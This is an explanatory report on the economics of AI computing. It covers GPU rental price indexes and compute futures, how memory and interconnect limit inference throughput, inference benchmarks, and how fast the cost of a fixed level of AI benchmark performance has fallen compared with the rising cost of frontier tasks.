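| Platts | On-demand and interruptible rental | Average of neoclouds' prices |

The rental figures disagree partly because customers get different terms. On-demand customers can leave at any time, so the owner bears the risk of an idle chip and charges for it. In late 2024, on-demand H100s cost $2.85 to $3.15 an hour, about 50% more than on a one-year contract. The composite was higher still, probably because of the weight it gives to hyperscalers.

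Advertised prices also differ from the prices customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from the same week in October. An index of neocloud transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, 29% higher.

This gap affects the trend because it isn't constant. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract rate rose 38% while the composite fell 1%. SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand providers usually keep prices fixed and let utilisation vary, so their prices stay flat for months and then jump. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February, so customers couldn't rent them at the posted rates. Intel's list prices caused the same problem for the microprocessor index.

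None of these indexes is ideal for estimating the cost of training a frontier model. AI labs mostly sign four- or five-year deals for tens of thousands of GPUs at once, on private terms, and SemiAnalysis estimates that such deals make up a very large part of the neocloud market. Compute Desk's index of bulk deals probably comes closest, but the company has a commercial interest in the index's use because futures contracts settle against it.

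### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something delivered or settled later. An AI company could use one to protect itself against rising rents, and a neocloud against falling rents. Forecasters would also get a public price for computing power one, two or three years ahead, set by people with money at stake.

CME Group (2026), the largest US derivatives exchange, announced in August that it would launch two futures contracts on October 5, pending regulatory review, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each would be based on a Silicon Data index and represent a month's rent of one chip, or roughly $2,000 for an H100 at the index's autumn level of $2.77 an hour. According to Al Bayan's column, the contracts would run up to 36 months ahead.

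The same month, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). It describes a fragmented market in which buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private. The CFTC worried that dominant companies could manipulate the price, and that an hour of computing from one provider isn't interchangeable with an hour from another. Al Bayan's column describes a similar problem in 1999, when traders tried to create a market in internet bandwidth but struggled to agree on a standard unit. The effort collapsed along with its backer, Enron.

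CME's contracts can't start trading before early 2027 because the CFTC has extended its review by at least 60 days, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese report based on the Financial Times. The first futures opened in Europe. In early December 2026, Compute Desk announced cash-settled contracts for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on a trading venue regulated in Cyprus and open only to professional members.

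Even a busy market would have limits as a forecasting tool. An H100 contract for 2029 would give the expected rent of a seven-year-old chip. To estimate the price per unit of speed for the computing developers will use then, a forecaster would need a contract on that year's newest chip, which Nvidia may not have announced yet.

### What scarcity does to a technology series

The contract rate for renting an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the chip's performance did not change. Any series built from rental prices would show this as a fall in computing performance per dollar.

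The rise after October 2025 is large enough to change a trend fitted over several years. The midpoint of the one-year contract range fell about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, but only about 8% a year from early 2023 to March 2026.

The earlier figure, too, reflects more than technology. GPUs were in short supply in 2023 and early 2024, so rents fell afterwards partly because the shortage eased. A series exaggerates progress if it starts in a shortage and ends in a glut, and understates it if the order is reversed.

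Comparing rents with the break-even rate helps separate the two. Under the cost assumptions above, the H100's contract rate was 6% below break-even in October 2025 and 31% above it in March 2026. The percentages depend on those assumptions, but the swing is due to the rent alone. However, a shortage also changes the break-even rate, because it raises server prices and lengthens the useful life of old chips. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing some H100 contracts until 2028.

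Epoch AI's purchase-price series, by contrast, would miss much of a shortage like the one in 2026, because it ends in 2025, mostly uses one price per chip and leaves out servers. It is a better guide than rental prices to how much computing chipmakers can offer per dollar, but in a shortage it overstates how much a developer can get. A developer renting H100s on a fixed budget got 28% fewer hours in March 2026 than in October 2025.

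Shortages don't affect all buyers in the same way. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that AI token prices fell sharply in 2026 while GPU rents rose sharply. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Comparing the prices of old and new chips on the same day avoids the problem, because a general shortage affects both. On Nebius's October list, a B200 cost 17% less than an H100 per unit of rated 8-bit speed, and a B300 cost 7% less. These gaps are much smaller than launch prices would suggest.

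Asking prices for hardware also differ less between older and newer chips than the chips' best specifications imply. Hashrate Index lists a new B300 server at $68,035 per GPU. At the same price per unit of 8-bit speed, an H100 would be worth about $29,800, close to the $30,750 that sellers ask for refurbished ones. At the same price per unit of 4-bit speed, it would be worth only about $19,200. Buyers apparently don't pay in full for the B300's 4-bit speed, which fits the evidence that real workloads gain less from low precision than rated speeds imply.

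Same-day comparisons fail when a shortage affects one chip more than another. Ornn's figures imply that the H200's rental price nearly doubled relative to the H100's between January and October 2026, although the two chips have the same rated speed.

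## Measuring chips by the AI work they do

The H200's growing premium over the H100 in 2026 came from its memory. For much AI work, the size and speed of a chip's memory determine how many users it can serve. Some researchers therefore compare chips by the AI work they do, either calculated from a model of the hardware or measured on real machines.

### Reading a prompt and writing the answer

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them for thousands of tokens. Each token of the answer depends on the ones before it, so the model generates them one at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each one.

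Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, according to GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, so reading all the parameters once takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes about 140 milliseconds at the H100's 8-bit speed, so the chip's rated speed determines how long the prompt takes. Each token of the answer needs only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic but still requires reading all the parameters, so the chip spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

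The remedy is to serve many users with each pass. Erdil works out the number of requests at which arithmetic and memory take equally long:

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

As before, p is the storage per parameter, C is the chip's speed and B is the speed of its memory. For this model on an H100, b* is about 300. At b*, each user gets 48 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 14,000 a second in total. Handling fewer requests at once raises the cost per token, and handling more makes every user wait longer without lowering it.

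This calculation only works for short texts. A model also stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every earlier token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Llama 3 70B keeps about 160,000 numbers per token, or 0.16 MB at 8 bits each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the parameters leave 10 GB free, enough for about 60,000 tokens. Shared among 300 users, that is 200 tokens each.

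The chip must also read a conversation's cache for every token it adds. With 100,000 tokens of context, the cache is 16 GB and takes about 5 milliseconds to read, which limits output to about 200 tokens a second per H100, however many chips hold the model. That is a seventieth of the rate for short texts, even though the chip's FLOP/s is the same. Newer models compress the cache or read only part of it, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

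### Memory size and links between chips

Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. *AgentX* (2026), by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra of SemiAnalysis, gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. It needs less arithmetic per token than Llama 3 70B but 23 times the storage. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s, because at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 1.4 of the chips' combined 1.44 terabytes of memory and leaves almost no room for caches.

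A model that doesn't fit on one chip has to run on several, and the chips must exchange results at every layer of the model. Erdil's formula for the time per token on G chips, slightly simplified, is:

time per token = 2 × L × s × t × (√G − 1) + (time on one chip ÷ G)

L is the number of layers, s is the number of exchanges per layer (usually 4), and t is the time a message takes between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond at best. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. On H100s, with 300 requests at a time, the formula gives:

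| Chips | Waiting for other chips | Arithmetic and memory | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 5.2 ms | 170 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 310 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.3 ms | 208 | 15 |

Spreading the model over four chips adds almost nothing to the cost per token. Going from four chips to 16 less than doubles the speed but more than doubles the cost, and beyond 16 the speed falls. A chip's cost per token therefore depends on how fast each user wants the answer. The formula is rough for very large groups, where engineers would arrange the exchanges between chips differently.

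Links are fastest within a group of chips built to work together. Nvidia links H200s in groups of eight and GB300s in groups of 72 that fill a rack. A very large model running on H200s has to use the slower network between servers.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that combines these limits into one number (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the modelled workload is an AI agent with a context of 262,000 tokens, all of it already cached, and each request adds about 1,000 new tokens. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once, based on its arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and support for low-precision formats.

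On this workload a GB300 can do 8 times as much as H200. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two more of Epoch AI's ratios: 25 times for the GB300 over the H100, and 1.9 times for the GB300 over the B300, a nearly identical chip that comes in groups of eight. Together they imply this scale:

| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Index (H100 = 1) |
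|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 3 |
| B300, in groups of 8 | 2.3 | 13 |
| GB300, in groups of 72 | 2.5 | 25 |

The chips in the first two rows differ only in memory. The H200 has 1.8 times the H100's memory capacity and 1.4 times its bandwidth, yet it scores about three times as high. The size of the model probably explains most of the gap. If the parameters take up 50 GB of each chip's memory, an H100 has 30 GB left for caches and an H200 has 91 GB.

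Measurements of real chips show the same effect. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a B300 server and a B200 server. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but its server held caches for almost twice as many tokens (43 million versus 22 million).

When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's measured throughput was about half the modelled figure. The index estimates what the hardware could do, without allowing for immature software or the quirks of particular models. The gap matters a lot for estimating how many agents the world's chips can run, but less for comparing chips. The ratio between the GB300 and the H200 stays at 8 if both fall short by half, though one validation on one model can't show whether they do.

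Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li estimated that the world's agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while 8-bit peak speed grew 2.6-fold. By then, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak speed.

The total agent capacity of the stock of chips is growing 4.6-fold a year, but that rate should fall. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if new supply keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold. The total grew faster than new supply because it started from a base of mostly older chips, which buyers can only replace once.

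### Benchmarks on real machines

Instead of modelling a chip's performance, testers can run the work and time it. The longest-running effort to do this is MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons. In its main division, everyone runs the same AI model on the same data and must reach a set accuracy, but competitors choose their own software and number formats. Lambda, a cloud company, used MLPerf Inference v6.0 to compare four GB300s with four B200s, using the same software and precision. It had no result for four B200s, so it halved one for eight. The GB300s generated 1.29 times as many tokens per second when speed per user didn't matter and 1.22 times as many when it did. Both gains are smaller than the rise in rated 4-bit speed, which was at least 1.5-fold.

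A newer MLPerf test publishes results for a range of loads. Nexithon Technologies compares two of these results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 tokens a second, and the first token took more than 9 seconds for one request in ten. With five requests at once, it generated 804 tokens a second and each user got 161.

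The two results differ 61-fold, even though both describe the same kind of machine. A buyer with a deadline should count only the requests that finish in time, a measure known as goodput.

InferenceX, run by SemiAnalysis, began with prompts and answers of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Its newer test, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of people using a coding agent. In runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the recorded pauses between turns and the length of each answer stay constant, and every conversation contains a unique marker that stops the server from reusing one user's cache for another. Software, precision and the number of chips may vary.

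SemiAnalysis ranks chips at the same speed per user because the cost per token depends on that speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison*, a million tokens from an earlier Kimi model cost $0.38 on a GB300 in fixed-length tests when each user gets 103 tokens a second. At 143 tokens a second, 39% faster, the cost more than doubles to $0.88.

The AA-AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting set targets for output speed and the wait for the first token. It then divides the throughput by the number of chips, by the power they draw during the test, and by their rent, according to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

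The results can be far more extreme than Epoch AI's. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. Nvidia says the comparison used DeepSeek V4 Pro at one of the benchmark's stricter speed targets. At 1.4 agents per chip, a server with eight H200s serves only 11. A chip that can barely meet the speed target serves very few agents, so a looser target would shrink the gap.

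### Software updates after the sale

A chip's benchmark score usually changes after launch, even though its rated speed stays the same. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software alone raised training speeds by about 20% on AMD's chips and by 20% to 85% on Nvidia's, depending on the model. If throughput rises 50% after a chip is sold, the cost of a given amount of work falls by a third, although the owner paid nothing more for the hardware.

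Rankings can flip in the same way. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on AgentX, when both used popular open software, until August 21, 2026, when an update made the B200 better value. On Kimi K3, the B200 did very badly at first because the software couldn't combine two techniques the model needed on that chip.

A chip's output also depends on the equipment around it. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which a B300 server ran recorded coding sessions for eight hours. With caches on shared flash drives as well as in the chips' own memory, the server generated 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as it did without the drives. Without them, 60% of its work on prompts went into recomputing text it had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an incentive to choose a workload that needs it.

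For a price series, this means the results depend on when the chips are tested. Scoring each chip once, at launch, misses later gains, while comparing old and new chips today can understate what the old ones can do, because programmers stop tuning for them. Quilici and colleagues say this partly explains Hopper's weak results on Kimi K3. InferenceX reruns its tests when the software changes and keeps the old results, so a researcher can directly measure one chip's software gains over time.

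### From the H200 to the GB300, per dollar

Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000 and uses the same figure for the H200. Its data imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, or 1.6 times as much. The table shows what a buyer pays for enough GB300 capacity to do the work of one H200.

| Measure of work | GB300 compared with H200 | Price of one H200's work | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
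| 8-bit peak speed | 2.5 times | $16,800 | 1.5-fold |
| TPP (4-bit speed for the GB300) | 3.8 times | $11,100 | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI's index | 8 times | $5,250 | 5-fold |
| The index, if only the GB300 falls short by half | 4 times | $10,500 | 2.5-fold |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41 times | $1,020 | 25-fold |

Both prices are from the same year, so these are gains from choosing the newer chip, not yearly rates of progress. The prices leave out servers and racks, which probably cost more for the GB300. Nvidia reports a cost per token up to 10 times lower on AgentX.

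Rental prices suggest that the bigger ratios don't apply to most customers. In late 2026 an H200 rented for about $6.50 an hour, and smaller Blackwell clusters for $10 to $12. On Epoch AI's agent workload, the H200 does an eighth of the work for more than half the price, so nobody running that workload would willingly choose it. Yet demand for old chips is strong. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's interim chief executive, customers renewing contracts for Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Some of them couldn't get Blackwell chips. Others presumably use their H200s for smaller models, shorter texts or training, where the H200 compares much better.

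AgentX has several such cases. With few users, the H200 is competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar even on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and falls behind only when caches fill its memory. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, B200 and B300 servers deliver more per dollar than the 72-chip racks, the reverse of what the index implies. The smaller model gains little from a bigger group of chips, and programmers hadn't yet tuned the software for racks. The gap between generations also varies by model. Nvidia reports that the GB300 does up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3.

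Chipmakers also differ in price. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 was 4% faster than Nvidia's GB300 on a GLM model but did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar. Nearly all of that advantage comes from its lower cost.

### Why Vera Rubin is a smaller step

Epoch AI's index rises about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, compared with 8-fold in the previous step, from Hopper to Blackwell. Blackwell brought several changes that suited long agent sessions. Memory per chip doubled to 288 GB, groups of linked chips grew from eight to 72, and the tensor cores gained a 4-bit format (FP4). Vera Rubin has much faster memory, but its memory capacity and group size are unchanged, and Blackwell already had FP4.

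Nvidia itself reports a much larger gain, up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But that figure is for 160 tokens a second per user, a speed at which the GB300 probably has little throughput left. In training, where such speed targets don't apply, ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* puts Nvidia's gain at no more than 2-fold per GPU, close to Epoch AI's estimate for agents.

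The 2.2-fold gain is per chip, so a higher price would offset part of it. If Vera Rubin costs 1.6 times as much as the GB300, matching the last price rise, agent capacity per dollar would grow only about 1.4-fold.

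## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

A better chip lowers the cost of running a given AI model, but customers can also save money by switching models. If a new model with a tenth of the parameters answers the same questions as well as the old one, an answer gets cheaper even on the same chip. To capture this gain, researchers track the fixed-performance price, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score.

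### The threshold method

A researcher first chooses a benchmark and a score on it, the threshold. She then goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the threshold at a lower price than every earlier qualifying model. This leaves a list of record-low prices, and she fits a line to their logarithms:

log(lowest price) = a − β × year

The price then falls by a factor of e^β a year.

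Appenzeller (2024) applied a simple version of this method to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, matched that score at 6 cents per million tokens, a 1,000-fold drop in price. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. Appenzeller concluded that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year.

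He looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and at a single benchmark whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks and many more suppliers. Here is one of their series, for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology:

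| Release date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Sellers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so each price in the series is a weighted average of the two. Cottier and colleagues counted three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so their weighting gives a price of $37.50 per million tokens. Appenzeller's plain average gives $45.

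A line fitted to these six prices falls 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall a year. If the series had ended in May 2024, its first and last prices would have given a fall of more than 130-fold a year, because the price fell 46-fold in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash and then hardly changed for seven months.

### Why the rates run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year

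Cottier and colleagues set a new threshold each time a model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, and fitted a line for each threshold with at least four record-low prices. The rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The table compares one of the slowest series with the fastest.

| | One of the slowest | The fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA Diamond |
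| Threshold | 71% | 53% |
| First model and price | GPT-3.5 Turbo, $3.25 | GPT-4o, $7.50 |
| Last model and price | Phi 4, $0.12 | Phi 4, $0.12 |
| Time between them | 18 months | 7 months |
| Total fall | 27-fold | over 60-fold |
| Fitted rate | 9-fold a year | about 900-fold a year |

Both series end with the same model, on the same day and at the same price. The GPT-4o series starts at a price about twice as high and is less than half as long. The fitted line falls about 53-fold over the seven months. It would reach about 900-fold if it continued at the same pace for another five months, but no price in the data fell that much in a year.

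The starting price matters because prices in these data seem to have a floor. No model in the series costs less than 7 cents per million tokens, so the price of reaching a threshold can fall only 46-fold if it starts at $3.25, but more than 500-fold if it starts at GPT-4's $37.50. Thresholds set by a cheap model will therefore tend to show slower price declines.

The fastest rate also depends on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly 53%, the same as GPT-4o. At 52% it wouldn't have qualified, and the next record-low prices would have come from DeepSeek-V3 later in December and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The fitted price decline would then be about 150-fold a year instead of 900-fold. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond scores at about 3 percentage points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

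The cheapest-model rule also often selects a model much better than the threshold requires. On the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark, the last record-low price for a threshold of 23% came from Phi 4, which scored 65%. The rule doesn't account for how many customers bought the cheapest model. Because only new records enter the fit, a price that stays flat for a year after the last record doesn't reduce the measured rate of decline.

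When Cottier and colleagues dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. They concluded that price falls had recently accelerated, since rates also rose for performance levels that models had reached before 2024. But dropping the early data also shortens every series, and a single cheap release has a large effect on a short series. Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest rates might not persist.

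### Price per token and the length of answers

Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Customers pay for the tokens in this working, so a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cost $60 per million output tokens in 2024, the same as GPT-3 at launch, but used far more tokens.

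The omission made little difference for the models that Cottier and colleagues did include. They estimated six trends in the full cost of running a benchmark, and these costs fell about as fast as prices per token. In the trend with the biggest gap, the cost fell 200-fold per year while the price per token fell 400-fold.

Since then, answers have become much longer. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the length of models' responses on benchmarks grew about 2.2-fold a year. According to DoiT, a cloud services company, a preprint by Bai and colleagues found that AI agents used up to 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models use to chat about code. Token use also varied up to 30-fold between runs, so a cost per task based on a single run could be off by more than prices fall in a year. Zhu found that across the AI market, reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices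 fell.

The price per token and the cost per task can therefore move in opposite directions. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives an example from September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the charge for storing text that the model will reuse, but it cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' benchmark suite, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because its answers and reasoning were more expensive.

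Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Denain, gives an example in the other direction. Answering about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, that December. The total cost fell only about 3-fold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A price-per-token series would have shown AI getting more expensive.

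### The cost of a benchmark score since 2023

In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured the cost of answering a benchmark question instead of the price per token. They used five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. A reasoning model's score depends partly on how many tokens it may use, so they simulated token budgets to get several combinations of score and cost for each model. The lowest cost of reaching each score on a given date forms the cost frontier, and they measured how fast it fell.

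The cost of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after four quarters, a 13-fold fall.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7-fold to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16-fold to 19-fold |
| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

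This range is far narrower than 9-fold to 900-fold, and the average isn't far above the 5-fold to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found by pricing whole benchmark runs.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, illustrates the trend with GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

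The cost in that example falls much faster than the report's average. At 13-fold a year, a cost falls 47-fold in 18 months. A decline that starts at 66% a quarter and slows evenly towards 32% gives a fall of roughly 140-fold. The example may be closer to the best case than to what a customer should expect.

The last two rows of the table matter most when using these numbers, because the 13-fold yearly fall averages scores that models reached recently with scores they reached long ago. A sample with more new scores would show a faster fall, and one with only old scores would show a fall closer to 4.7-fold. The slowdown is pronounced in only three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

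Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability while it has no competition, and that rivals and better engineering then bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from a shrinking profit margin, and the cost of producing an answer falls more slowly than its price.

In a comment on the summary, Nils Lehr raised the related objection that some of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users, because investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses.

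Lower profit margins and below-cost pricing can explain only part of the long-run fall in prices. A company that keeps 90% of its revenue as profit can cut its price 10-fold by selling at cost, but only once, and that is less than one year of the average 13-fold annual decline. Selling at half of cost would lower the price by another factor of two. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 370,000-fold in five years, so nearly all of that fall must come from cheaper production. Margins could still account for much of the decline in the first few months after a model reaches a new score.

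Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for useful work. They argue that although developers train models to do well on popular tests, this alone can't explain the result.

Another commenter on the summary pointed out that the cost of finished work also includes retries and human checking. If an engineer who costs $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each answer, the checking costs $20. Cutting the model's cost from 30 cents to almost nothing then reduces the total by less than 2%.

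### AI compared with electricity, batteries and computing

Roodman and Bye report that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples appear to compare log rates. Dividing AI's log rate of 2.56 a year by 18 gives 0.14 for batteries, which matches the 100-fold fall between 1991 and 2024 in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. The other rates follow in the same way:

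| Technology | Log rate of decline | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2.56 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing, up to 2001 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century up to 1973 | 0.05 | 5% |

At these rates, the cost of computing falls 8-fold over five years, and the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 370,000-fold. Comparing log rates makes this difference look small.

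The rates cover different periods, however. The AI figures are measured only from 2023, and Tom's Hardware notes that the earlier part of the AI curve relies on extrapolation and outside research. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since GPT-3's full release in November 2021. The computing rate is an average over six decades, some of them slow. In Nordhaus's fastest decade, 1985 to 1995, the log rate was 0.74, and AI's is three and a half times that. Extending the computing series past 2001 would probably widen the gap again, because ordinary processors improved more slowly after 2005. The electricity series stops before solar power became cheap.

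The computing series also tracks the price of arithmetic, so it leaves out improvements in the programs that use it. The AI series reflects both cheaper arithmetic and better programs. A fairer comparison would track the cost of solving a fixed problem on a computer, including the savings from better algorithms.

### What the hardest tasks cost

All of these series track the price of a level of performance after some model has reached it. They don't track the cost of the best performance available each year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this cost may be rising fast.

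Ord builds on the work of METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years, from seconds to hours. By Ord's figures, models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold over the same period, and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold (about 5-fold a year). Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost, but Ord thinks the cost of reaching each new horizon has probably grown exponentially too.

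To compare models of different ability, he defines an hourly cost:

hourly cost = cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of that task in human hours

If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same, and AI keeps the same price advantage over people. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with human workers even as they become more capable.

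Ord estimated this cost from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money spent per task. The curves rise steeply and then flatten out. On each curve he found the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot. METR's total spending on each model doesn't give this cost, because METR keeps spending until the model stops improving, and often well after that.

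At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits they cost far more. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. Each success costs even more than these figures, because half of the attempts at a model's horizon fail.

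Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and where the curves flatten. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses of AI agents will increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because the chart covers only a few models and Ord suspects that METR's cost estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high. He also compared hourly cost with horizon rather than release date. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both had a lowest hourly cost of 40 cents.

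Denain's reply for Epoch AI mainly addressed a related essay, in which Ord argued that recent training methods help models chiefly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but long outputs add to the cost of every use. Denain agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the cost of each use can be high at first, but he argues that it doesn't stay high. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best at its release, so the comparison doesn't show how cheap the same performance becomes later.

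Denain roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold each year. Developers can lower the cost by training small models on the output of large ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and running them more efficiently on better chips. In his example, the first AI able to build a complex piece of economic software might do so for $50,000. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, the same work would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

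He considers Cottier and colleagues' price series weak evidence for this purpose because it excludes reasoning models and tasks that benefit from long outputs.

### How both trends can hold at once

Suppose the hardest task AI can do this year costs $10, and each year's hardest task costs three times as much as the previous year's. Once AI can do a task, the cost of that task falls 10-fold a year.

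| Task that AI can first do in | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Year 1 | | $30 | $3 | $0.30 |
| Year 2 | | | $90 | $9 |
| Year 3 | | | | $270 |

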